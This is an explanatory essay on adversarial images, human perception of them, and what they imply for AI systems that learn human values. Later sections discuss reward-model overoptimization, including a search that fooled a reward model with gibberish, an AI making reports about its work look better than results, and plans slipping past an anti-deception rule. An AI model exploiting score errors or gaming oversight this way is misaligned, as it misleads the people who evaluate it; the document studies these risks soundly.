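In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed volunteers strange pictures, told them that a machine had named the objects in them, and in most of the experiments asked them to guess the machine's answers. Four of the eight experiments used 48 of the formula-based pictures evolved by Nguyen and colleagues, and another used eight evolved pictures that look like static. The other three used altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures.

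In every experiment, more than 80% of the volunteers matched the machine's labels more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this measure hides how weak the agreement was. With 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, random guessing gives one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. By the binomial formula, 26% of people guessing at random would get two or more matches and 37% would get exactly one, so about 45% would count as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 volunteers in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on half the pictures or more.

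The table compares the original measure with the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

| Pictures | Choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved, formula-based | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved, formula-based | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved, formula-based | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
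| Evolved, formula-based | 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Evolved static | Eight pictures for each label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered textures | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Average agreement is above chance in every row, so something in the pictures suggests the machine's label. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colours and simple shapes to rule out the other labels. They showed people ten of the evolved pictures, each with the network's label and three others. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random, but only 28.5% when those labels also suited the picture, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing.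 For example, the network labelled a glowing orange curve a "volcano" with over 99% confidence, but to a person it could just as well be a lighter, a missile or a table lamp, all of which were among the network's 1,000 categories.

The test was demanding because the researchers chose difficult rival labels. But agreement also depended heavily on the picture. For the same ten categories, the researchers also tested the evolved pictures that another group of volunteers had rated least like the category. People did worse than chance on these pictures even when the rival labels were random, although the network was just as confident.

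The static in Zhou and Firestone's experiment may also have been unusually easy, since they noticed a small object in each picture, often near the centre. Dujmović and colleagues made new static and asked people which of three pictures matched a label. People did no better than chance, either overall or on any single picture.

Their last experiment is the most relevant to the alien-concept reading. They chose 20 pictures that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Any two of the networks agreed more than 90% of the time, but people did slightly worse than chance at choosing the networks' label when the rival labels also suited the picture. The networks evidently share a response to these pictures that people lack. The experiment doesn't show whether that response is informative about real objects or is a shared mistake.

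### Small changes that influence people

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher the tiny changes in an ordinary adversarial example, since eyes and screens may be unable to resolve them. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found that such changes have a slight effect on human perception. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, with no time limit. An attack had altered one version towards, for example, "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they asked people to choose the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one. The photograph might show an omelette, so neither answer was obviously right.

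Because both questions used the same pairs, people couldn't do well by picking the more distorted picture. They gave the answer expected from the attack about 56% of the time, averaged over changes of 2 to 16 brightness levels out of 256, and 52% of the time when the changes were only two levels. A network that had played no part in making the changes gave that answer 85.3% of the time. People made few errors when naming what the altered photographs showed, even at 16 levels.

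An attack also nudges visible features slightly towards the target class, as Goh's leakage experiment showed. People might respond only to those nudges, so their responses don't establish that they perceive non-robust features, even weakly. One of Veerabadran and colleagues' findings is some evidence for this. People preferred the changes made with a transformer to those made with a convolutional network, and the transformer's changes contained more edges. The difference in edge strength also predicted which picture people chose, though only weakly (a correlation of 0.16).

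Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, made larger changes, moving photographs of 150,528 pixel values by a straight-line distance of up to 30. A distance of 30, spread evenly, changes each value by $30/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 8% of its range. Random noise of that size doesn't stop people from recognizing a picture, and two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. Volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine kinds of animal.

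Image changes made with a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people, but those made with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a large one. Changes meant only to disrupt recognition led to about 90% of people's answers no longer matching the original animal. Changes aimed at a particular new animal led people to choose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. People needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did for the same disruption.

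A change can be small in pixel distance and still alter what a picture shows. This is a problem for the usual definition of a robust feature, which assumes that the allowed changes don't matter to people. Even the common limit of 8/255 per pixel may sometimes be too large. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks* (2025) describes attacks within that limit on an unusually robust classifier. The researchers found that the changes "not infrequently" affected their own perception in much the same way as the classifier's.

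Standard networks' features remain just as alien after Gaziv and colleagues' result. Both networks could change the images by the same amount, but only the robust one found changes that people could see as another animal. The changes were several times stronger than usual, which should have helped if the standard network's patterns were merely too faint for people to see.

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) also tested for this sensitivity in single neurons of monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The neurons were about as sensitive to small, deliberately designed changes in images as the units of adversarially trained networks. One neuron normally responded most to pressure gauges, but when the images were slightly altered, it responded most to pictures of dogs.

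This doesn't mean that the monkey saw a pressure gauge. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, argued that the brain probably represents a category by the activity of many neurons together, so changing one neuron's response needn't change what the animal sees. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) partly answers this objection, because subtle changes to pictures shifted the activity of whole groups of neurons in directions the researchers had chosen. We can learn whether what the animal sees has also changed only by testing its behaviour.

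### Where robust networks and people disagree

Gaziv and colleagues' pictures show that people and robust networks respond to some of the same features, but not that they draw category boundaries in the same places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether the boundaries match, using four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, they searched an image generator's output for pictures that the two labeled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty volunteers then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

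Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it. The average for the four had to be 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagreed and any answer a person gave matched exactly one of them. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed a given classifier's probabilities, that classifier agreed with them 85.5–87.9% of the time. In the real data, none of the four agreed with people clearly more often than the others, even on the pictures where all ten people gave the same answer.

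A comparison with 17 other robust classifiers avoids this problem, since the researchers used none of them to make the pictures. On average, these classifiers agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers agreed with people no more often than the less robust ones.

Two of these 17 classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, about as often as a classifier agreed with a person. If robust networks shared a concept that differed from ours, they should agree with one another more than with us. On these pictures, at least, each classifier seems to differ from human judgment largely in its own way, which counts against the alien-concept reading.

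*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) collected more than 100,000 judgments of ambiguous digits to measure how much human observers differ. When people disagree about a borderline picture, a network can't agree with all of them, so the rate at which people agree with each other is a fairer target than 100%.

### A signal in X-rays

Medical images provide a clearer case of information that people can't see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' recorded race from X-rays and other scans, which doctors don't know how to do by eye. Given X-rays of one patient recorded as belonging to a particular group and one who wasn't, the networks gave the first patient the higher score for that group 91–99% of the time. The networks could still predict race when the researchers filtered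 the X-rays until the images looked blank. Obvious explanations such as body-mass index didn't account for the networks' accuracy, since body-mass index alone scored only 55% on the same measure, and guessing scores 50%. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, had reported the result a year earlier.

These networks must be using something real in the images, but nobody knows what it is. It might come from patients' bodies, from differences in their health and medical care, or from how hospitals take and process X-rays. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can also learn recorded race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. The source could again be the patient or the instrument, since devices that measure blood oxygen through the skin are less accurate for people with darker skin.

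In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasounds, even at hospitals that had not supplied the training data. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to other hospitals. The researchers concluded that the networks predicted race by detecting other characteristics that happened to be more common in one group than another. The X-ray networks did work at other hospitals, so the same explanation may not apply to them.

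### Lens flares, emeralds and photographs

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argued that researchers had too readily assumed that whatever a network learns must be either signal or noise. Ilyas and colleagues had shown that non-robust features are more than noise, because they help classify new photographs. But they might be artifacts, which Buckner defined as predictive patterns produced by the way we record or process the data. (The artifact reading is a separate claim, about how maximizing inputs arise.)

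A lens flare in a photograph, for example, can be used to work out where the sun was, but it comes from the camera's lens, and nothing in the scene has its shape. Buckner also described a forest on a cycling route where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a visual migraine. The migraine's zigzag pattern was a perfect sign of being in that forest, but it wasn't part of the forest.

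A mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Suppose we approximate a signal that jumps from −1 to 1 with a sum of $n$ smooth waves:

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

Just after the jump, the sum overshoots to about 1.18, even though the signal never exceeds 1. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't get rid of it. The overshoot is a reliable marker of where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal, so whether a pattern counts as an artifact depends partly on what we want to know.

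Buckner connected this to a puzzle about induction, the practice of generalizing from past cases to new ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time $t$ and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". The two rules differ only about emeralds after $t$, for which we have no data. We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before $t$ and green afterwards) would have to mention a time to define "green".

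Nakkiran's artificial feature equals furriness on every natural photograph and minus furriness on everything else. It has the same structure as "grue", except that it switches at the boundary between natural photographs and other inputs instead of at a moment in time. Accuracy on natural photographs can't distinguish it from ordinary furriness, however many photographs we collect. A search for a maximizing input moves directly into the region where such rules give different values.

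The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that we prefer "green" because evolution gave us a sense of similarity that had worked for our ancestors. Buckner pointed out that this gives us a practical reason to trust our own categories but doesn't show that other categories would fail. Some birds, for instance, have an extra type of colour receptor, and feathers that look uniformly dark to us may look patterned to these birds. We would be wrong to dismiss those patterns as unreal because we can't see them. A network might likewise have found regularities that we did not evolve to notice.

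This is more plausible for some categories than others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that for everyday objects such as dogs and chairs, there may be no better way to predict membership than by the features people use, but that alien concepts are much more likely in theoretical science. Buckner's main example, protein folding, is of the second kind. Networks that predict how a protein will fold may rely on complex patterns, spread along the whole molecule, that people can't easily grasp.

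### Evidence for an airplane and being an airplane

These cases are easier to sort out if we distinguish evidence that a thing belongs to a category from what makes it belong. Evidence is anything that makes it more likely that the thing belongs.

Suppose a collection has ten equally common classes, and 60% of the airplane pictures have a blue background, compared with 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a picture with a blue background shows an airplane is

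$$\frac{0.1\times 0.6}{0.1\times 0.6+0.9\times 0.1}=0.4$$

This is four times the probability for a random picture, so the background is good evidence. But painting the wall behind a truck blue doesn't turn the truck into an airplane, and an airplane parked on grass is still an airplane.

Several weak signs like this can together be strong evidence. Suppose a runway, a control tower, a hangar and a windsock are each also six times as common in airplane pictures as in others, and that within each class the five signs occur independently. A picture with all five signs then has odds of $6^5/9 = 864$ to 1 in favour of an airplane, or a probability of 99.9%. That figure is correct for this collection, where nearly every such picture contains an airplane. But someone who wanted to maximize the evidence could build an airfield with all five signs and no airplane. The probability would not apply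 to a picture of this airfield, because the picture came from a search for the signs and not from the collection.

Zhou and Firestone drew a similar distinction when they discussed what their volunteers had done. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is a dog. They suggested that the evolved pictures look more like bagels or pinwheels than like most other things on the list, but a classifier has no way to output "looks like a bagel but isn't one".

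People also recognize cats by signs such as pointed ears and whiskers, which a toy can have too. But when people learn that it's a toy, they stop calling it a cat, because they understand that the ears and whiskers were only signs. A standard classifier has learned to turn signs into a score, and training on labelled photographs does little to make it represent the difference between the signs and what they indicate.

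The pattern in an X-ray is strong evidence of a patient's recorded race, but race is a social category, and no pattern in an X-ray makes someone a member of it. Filtering the pattern out of the image would not change the patient's race.

### Four tests of a correct concept

These arguments suggest four tests for whether a network's concept is correct. The last two are based on Buckner's proposals for identifying artifacts.

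1. **Natural cases.** The concept gives the right answer on new, unaltered examples.
2. **Informed judgment.** On extreme inputs, people who know what the concept responds to accept its answer.
3. **Other learners.** Systems that learn in different ways find and use the same patterns.
4. **Intervention.** The concept's answer stays right when someone changes the pattern but leaves the thing itself alone.

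Non-robust features pass the test of natural cases, as the permuted-label experiment showed, but this test is easy to pass. Blue backgrounds also pass it, and so would a more extreme shortcut that Dujmović and colleagues mention. Other researchers added a single pixel to each CIFAR-10 picture to indicate its class, and networks trained on these pictures learned to use only that pixel. Success on natural cases may also depend on how people took the pictures. For example, Mouton and colleagues' standard network for tissue slides did far worse on altered images.

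Networks with different architectures share many non-robust features when they all learn from labelled pictures, but far fewer when they learn by other methods, as Li and colleagues found. People seem to make almost no use of these features. Yet a pattern can be real even if it fails this test, since no animal without the birds' extra colour receptor would discover the patterns on their feathers. An artifact can also pass, because every network trained on the doctored CIFAR-10 pictures could learn to use the extra pixel. Buckner recognized this difficulty. Agreement between methods is convincing only if they differ in whatever might have produced the artifact, so we need some idea of what that might be to choose suitable methods.

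None of the experiments with volunteers fully tested informed judgment. Zhou and Firestone came closest in their experiment with static, where people saw the label and five photographs of the object. People also got better at this task with practice, so first impressions can change. But nobody told them which patterns the network used or how well those patterns predict the class.

Such an explanation could sometimes change a judge's mind. If a picture contained a cat too faint to see, increasing the contrast would reveal it, and the judge would have to agree with the network. Changes made with robust networks are somewhat similar, because people see the new animal once the changes are large enough. The explanation for a standard network's static would probably be that many faint textures each tend to appear with cats in photographs. A judge could accept this and still deny that the static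 shows a cat, just as we would for the empty airfield.

The judge's opinion matters especially here because people labeled the pictures in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by looking at them. For these labels, what an informed person can recognize in a picture nearly defines which class it belongs to. The alien-concept reading therefore fails as an account of the whole concept "cat", although it is right that the network has found evidence that people overlook.

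Interventions support the same conclusion. An adversarial attack is an intervention that reverses the non-robust features but leaves the cat in the picture. If the standard network's concept depended on cats themselves, its answer would still be "cat", but the answer changes. Robust features track the picture's content better, though not perfectly. When Gaziv and colleagues changed them enough, people often saw a different animal too, so the content had changed along with the features.

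These interventions alter a finished picture, so researchers can't use them to learn whether a faint pattern came from the animal or from the camera. To find out, they would have to change the scene itself, for example by photographing cats and dogs in the same places with the same cameras and lighting, and then swapping the animals. A pattern that moved with the cats would be a real sign of cats, even if no one could see it. If it stayed with the camera or the background, it would be an artifact or a shortcut of the original collection. None of the studies of non-robust features described so far did this.

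The alien-concept reading is more plausible in medicine, where what a doctor sees doesn't determine whether a patient has a tumour. A later biopsy can show that the network was right and the doctor was wrong. A faint pattern in a scan might be the trace of a disease process that no one has learned to recognize. Buckner would prefer causal evidence. If treating the disease made the pattern disappear, and changing the hospital's scanner didn't affect it, we would have good reason to believe that the network had found part of the disease and not a quirk of the equipment.

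## What each reading implies for an AI that learns human values

An AI system could learn what people value much as a classifier learns "cat". People compare outcomes, the system fits a score to their answers, and it then chooses actions that lead to high-scoring outcomes. The highest-scoring outcome might be worthless to people, just as the image a classifier scores highest for "cat" can look like static. How likely this is depends on why maximizing inputs look strange and on how closely planning resembles a search through pixels.

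### From a class score to a score for outcomes

| | Image classifier | AI with learned values |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Labelled photographs | Outcomes that people have compared |
| Learned score | How much a picture counts as a cat | How good an outcome is |
| Search | Gradient ascent on pixels | A planner that compares possible actions |
| Result | Static with a high "cat" score | A plan with a high "good" score |

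The analogy gives reason to worry only if four things are true. First, a system can learn from examples how to score outcomes. Second, its scores are accurate for ordinary outcomes but not for all possible ones. Third, the planner looks for the plan whose outcome scores highest. Fourth, the plan it finds is as far from what people want as static is from a picture of a cat.

Chatbot developers already do something like the first step. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a network called a reward model to predict the choice. If the reward model gives the answers scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A is usually

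$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A lead of 2 points means a probability of 88%. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its earlier behaviour.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay by Davis, discusses the second premise. He argues that a score can be "right virtually all of the time on natural inputs" and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search. One of his examples is an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two high-dimensional spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million new ones, but its boundary between the two classes was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length.

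The network's rule is "outer sphere if $\sum_i\alpha_i x_i^2>1$". A random point spreads its length over all the axes, so the sum depends on the average of the $\alpha_i$, and any average between 0.59 and 1 gives the right answer. For a point along a single axis, the sum depends on only one $\alpha_i$. If that value is above 1, the network misclassifies a point on the inner sphere as being on the outer one. Random points almost never lie along an axis, so neither training nor testing reveals the error, but a search can find it easily.

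### One feature that matters and 2,500 that predict it

Suppose a system scores outcomes by

$$S=v+0.1\sum_{i=1}^{2500}w_i$$

Here $v$ is how well people's lives are going, and each $w_i$ is a weak feature that tends to go with it. Across ordinary outcomes, all the features have a standard deviation of 1, and each weak feature has a correlation of only 0.05 with $v$. If the weak features are otherwise independent, the whole score has a correlation of 0.94 with $v$.

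Now let a planner change the features by a total straight-line distance of 10. The score rises fastest if each feature changes in proportion to its weight, which gives

$$10\times\sqrt{1^2+2500\times 0.1^2}=10\sqrt{26}\approx 51$$

The feature that matters, $v$, rises by $10/\sqrt{26}$, or about 2, and contributes 2 of the 51 points. The weak features contribute the other 49, although each changes by only 0.2. If the planner had moved the whole distance along $v$, it would have raised $v$ by 10 but the score by only 10.

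No single weak feature looks unusual after a change of 0.2, so checking each feature separately would find nothing wrong. But the combination is very unusual. In ordinary outcomes, a rise of 2 in $v$ would come with about 25 points from the weak features. Here they contribute about 24 points more than that, an excess of nearly five standard deviations.

Whether those 49 points reflect any real benefit depends on what the weak features are. They might be smiling faces, cheerful messages and freshly painted houses, which are evidence that people are doing well but not what makes their lives good. In that case, the 49 points reflect no improvement in people's lives, and a planner could do harm while raising the score. Suppose one plan raises $v$ by 10 and changes nothing else, while another lowers $v$ by 5 and uses the rest of the distance on the weak features. The harmful plan raises the score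 by 38, compared with 10 for the good one.

The weak features might instead be 2,500 small goods, such as slightly cleaner air or a shorter wait at the clinic. The outcome is then better by the full 51 points, and someone who looked only at $v$ would be wrong to reject the plan. This is the alien-concept reading applied to values. But if people can't perceive the features, they can't tell this case from the first, because the score and the plan are the same in both.

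An experiment could in principle distinguish real goods from mere signs of them by changing one weak feature and measuring whether anyone is better off. But a change of 0.2 in one feature makes a difference of only 0.02 points. If the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, researchers would need about 20,000 cases with the change and 20,000 without it for the effect to be twice the standard error. Testing features in groups would require fewer cases, but a group might contain both real goods and mere signs of them.

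On the artifact reading, the strange outcome comes from the way the planner searches, so a different or more limited search might avoid it. Suppose the planner picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 ordinary outcomes. On average, this outcome scores about 47 points above the mean, nearly as much as the first search gained, but its $v$ is higher by 3 instead of 2, because the weak features still correlate with $v$ among ordinary outcomes.

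This kind of limit restricts how much $v$ can increase. Choosing from a million outcomes instead of a thousand raises $v$ only from 3.0 to about 4.6, while in the simple formula a direct search of length 100 would raise it by 20. Anyone who wanted a larger increase would be tempted to search harder and hope that the formula still held so far from ordinary outcomes.

### Maximizing a real reward model

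*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found the exact maximizing inputs of ten reward models among single-token answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or another short piece of text. The paper scored every token in each model's vocabulary, which contained about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. That is few enough to search exhaustively, which is impossible for pictures.

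The results were mostly sensible. One model's highest-scoring answer was "LOVE" and another's was "freedom". The lowest scores went to slurs, violent words and bits of computer code, but some models gave very low scores to ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear unusually often in answers that people rejected during training. If so, the models learned a pattern that predicts rejection and applied it where it has no bearing on whether an answer is good.

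Longer answers were stranger. The model that ranked "LOVE" first scored it 4.56, but a gradient search over three-token answers found that the same word with a pair of asterisks on each side, a common way to mark bold type, scored 9.05. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", the search found a longer answer that scored 9.68 and included "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The answer was ungrammatical but still about love and beauty. When the question was about the worst thing ever, one high-scoring answer included "This famous response WINS!"

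These answers seem to mix real content with superficial signs of quality. A person could recognize the praise of love as a relevant answer to the first question. The asterisks are more like the weak features in the first version of the example, since bold type may be common in good answers but doesn't improve their content.

A search with more freedom produced text with no recognizable answer. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to produce text that scored highly on a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. The search used only the reward model's scores and did not have to stay within normal language. The resulting jumble of code words and fragments from many languages scored 43.78 on average, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's answers and −3.42 for random tokens. All 800 pieces of gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers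 to the same prompts, one of which asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog.

By the formula for preferences, a lead of 26.3 points means odds of about 260 billion to 1 that a person would prefer the gibberish. Random tokens score low, so the model doesn't score all nonsense highly, and the search had to find particular kinds.

The wrong-concept reading fits this result best, at least when the score is used as a target. Someone who knew exactly which fragments raised the score would still not have a story about a girl and her dog. The alien-concept reading would need evidence that the same fragments predict good answers in ordinary text, or at least that separately trained reward models also score them highly. Zhang and colleagues also succeeded against a second reward model, but they ran a separate search for it, so they didn't test whether the same text would get high scores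 from both.

The gibberish also behaves differently from the 2,500 weak features. If its score came from many small contributions, removing the last eighth of the text should lower the score by about an eighth. In one version of the attack, removing it lowered the score from above 30 to about 7. The search seems to have found a particular combination that the reward model handles badly, which is more like one of Nakkiran's bugs than a large amount of weak evidence.

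The artifact reading is partly right. A search limited to single tokens finds "LOVE", while a search free to leave normal language finds gibberish. The two experiments used different reward models, so the search may not explain all of the difference. Still, developers who keep a chatbot close to ordinary writing have reason to expect better results than this attack produced. But restricting the search doesn't stop the reward model from scoring the gibberish highly, and any less restricted search could find it.

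### Whether better training would help

In some earlier arguments about AI risk, programmers leave out one part of human values. For example, an AI that valued pleasant experiences but had no equivalent of boredom might fill the universe with endless repetitions of the best one. Davis thinks this mistake is less likely with machine learning. The researcher Katja Grace has observed that image generators don't leave nostrils off faces, although a programmer writing a face generator by hand might.

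The more recent worry is more closely related to maximizing inputs. In a comment quoted by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a system might get parts of human values roughly right on its training examples, but "their max outside the training distribution is way different" from what people hoped for.

In a 2018 exchange that Davis quotes, Yudkowsky said he expected any function learned by gradient descent to contain "weird squiggles" of the sort that adversarial examples reveal, and doubted that realistic amounts of computing power could remove them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed. He thought that classifying every altered picture correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most pictures correctly, but he expected adversarial training to work with enough of both.

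Davis leans towards Christiano's view, mainly because of Gaziv and colleagues' pictures, in which small changes that made a robust network misclassify them also made people see a different animal. These results are good evidence that adversarial training makes networks respond to more of the features people use. They are weaker evidence about maximization, because robust networks' category boundaries still differ from people's, and more robust networks don't reliably have more recognizable metamers.

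Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, raised two further problems in a comment on the essay. Adversarial training requires a list of changes that an attacker may make, but nobody can list everything a very capable planner might try. It also requires correct labels for the altered examples. With pictures, researchers assume that a tiny change doesn't affect the label. They can't assume this about plans, because changing one digit in a dose of medicine can poison the patient.

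Having the system ask people about each altered plan would be slow and expensive. Dai also worried that human values might have adversarial examples of their own, so that some plans would mislead the people labelling them. He concluded that more adversarial training won't be enough, and that we probably need to understand how people reason about values well enough to find and correct such errors.

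Gaziv and colleagues' result supports both Dai's worry and Davis's hope, because people misjudged the pictures. But the volunteers saw each picture for less than a second. For important decisions, people can take their time, run trials and ask others, so one person's mistake doesn't have to decide the outcome. That is an advantage over a quick rating, although a plan designed to persuade could still mislead a whole committee.

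Another approach is to compare several reward models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses a search to find answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores low, on the theory that such answers are likely to be bad. The search selects for disagreement, so it can't show how common these answers are among high-scoring answers. It would also miss any mistake that both models make, and the transfer of adversarial examples between image classifiers suggests that shared mistakes could be common.

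### Whether a planner has to work against its own values

This concern might seem to apply only when someone is attacking the system. A public chatbot needs to withstand attacks because some users will try to trick it, but an AI planning a hospital's schedule may have no attackers. If it has learned roughly the right values, why would those values need protection from the system itself?

A planner can exploit errors in the values it has learned without any bad intentions. If it searches enough plans for the highest score, it will find plans that score highly because of those errors. In the same way, gradient ascent on a classifier's "cat" score finds static because the static scores highly. A call centre that pays staff for each call they finish will also get short calls, even if nobody there dislikes the customers.

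Some alignment researchers accept this and conclude that nobody should build a planner of that kind. They distinguish between wanting something and wanting a high evaluation of it. For example, one gardener at a village show might want to grow good tomatoes, while another wants the judge's highest mark. Only the second has a reason to wax the fruit and hide the bruises. The first may sometimes misjudge a tomato, but she gains nothing by fooling herself.

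On this view, an AI's values should guide which plans it considers, and the AI should never treat those values as a target to maximize. It would consider a few sensible plans, as people do, and choose the one that seems best. Its values could then be somewhat inaccurate without causing disaster. Similarly, if we ask an image generator for 10,000 faces and keep the five that a classifier scores highest, all five will probably be faces, because the generator rarely makes anything else.

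Critics reply that this moves the difficulty without removing it. Developers would still have to give the AI the right goal, since even a sincere gardener with a mistaken idea of a good tomato will grow the wrong fruit. Training also shapes which few plans the AI considers, so those plans can already reflect errors in the reward. If a reward model overrates a confident tone, for example, a chatbot trained on its scores will learn to sound confident. It will do so even when it writes a single answer and compares it with nothing, because the search already happened during training.

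The gibberish experiment is an extreme case of this. After training, the language model wrote high-scoring nonsense directly, without comparing thousands of possibilities for each prompt. So even if a finished system considers only a few plans, we still need to know how strongly its training favored exploiting errors in the score.

### Recognizing a cat and making the most cat-like image

Carlsmith offers a different reason for hope in an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems will acquire strange drives and that pursuing those drives to the limit would be catastrophic. Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI which optimizes the long-term future as hard as possible would need exactly the right values, but he argues that we don't need to build such an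 AI.

Carlsmith's alternative is an AI that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people or seize power. Such an AI has to recognize forbidden actions, which he compares to recognizing an unusual picture of a cat. A classifier that does this well can still fail when it is used to make the most cat-like image possible. That is a much harder test of the concept, because the search favors images that exploit the classifier's errors.

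He illustrates this with an AI that has learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. If the AI uses schmonesty only to rule out actions, the difference matters only when one of those cases comes up. People also differ slightly in their ideas of honesty, and we can often still trust them. Even if the AI looked for the most schmonest action, it isn't obvious why that action would involve taking over the world.

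Carlsmith has seen arguments that value is fragile, meaning that maximizing slightly wrong values over the long term leaves almost nothing worth having. He has seen no comparable argument for the separate claim that corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to accept correction and not seize power, is equally fragile.

The experiments on images support the distinction, but they also show that recognition can fail without any search. Mouton and colleagues' standard network became unreliable on tissue slides with altered contrast or blur. An AI that recognizes deception by fragile signs might fail in the same way when its task changes.

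A planner that never tries to maximize a rule can also find the rule's errors by considering many plans. Suppose an AI's rule against deception wrongly accepts one deceptive plan in 100,000. If the AI considers 20 such plans, the chance that one gets through is about 0.02%. If it considers a million, about ten will get through. Carlsmith discusses this as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which an AI with a strong goal may look for the closest harmful plan that its rules don't exclude. The rule is safest when the AI has no strong reason to look for plans that the rule only just allows.

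Carlsmith thinks strange motivations might be compatible with safety, especially in AI systems of intermediate ability that people can still restrict and check. But he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motivations in systems smarter than people.

### Where the comparison with images breaks down

A search through pixels can change each of 3,072 numbers separately, but a planner has a limited set of actions, and each one changes many things at once. For example, building a clinic improves people's health and also produces many of the usual signs of good health.

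Suppose the planner in the worked example has only 25 independent actions, each of which pushes on the 2,501 features in a random direction. A search of length 10 then raises the score by about 5 instead of 51, which keeps the outcome closer to ordinary ones. But the feature that matters still supplies only about 4% of the gain on average, so having fewer actions limits the gain without increasing that feature's share of it. Real actions do better than random ones only if they affect $v$ and its signs together, as the clinic does.

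A planner has much more freedom when it produces text, because an AI that writes a report or a computer program chooses each token separately. The reward models in these experiments scored text. An AI that can influence the reports people use to judge its work may also find it easier to make those reports more favorable than to improve the results they describe.

A second difference is that people largely agree about which ordinary photographs show cats, but agree much less about values. Christian and colleagues compared their reward models with rankings from a website where more than 12,000 people had chosen between pairs of things, people and ideas. The average rank correlation between a model and the human ranking was 0.29, which means they put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order. Two models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs.

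The models therefore had more in common with each other than with this group of people. Their training offers a simpler explanation for this than a shared alien concept of value. Many of them started from the same language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the starting model affects what a reward model favours. Reward models built on Llama tended to favour words about agency, such as achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, such as love and friendship. The difference shrank as the models learned from more human preferences. The website's users were also not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could ask for more context.

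The alien-concept reading is harder to dismiss for values than for cats, and also harder to confirm, because values lack agreed labels. Looking at a picture nearly settles whether it shows a cat, but a person's first reaction to an outcome doesn't settle whether it is good. People sometimes come to value things they once rejected, and an AI could in principle notice such a good before they do. But no independent test could show that the AI was wrong, as a biopsy can for a doctor's diagnosis of a tumour. People would have to judge the AI's claim using the same reasoning that it might have learned to manipulate.

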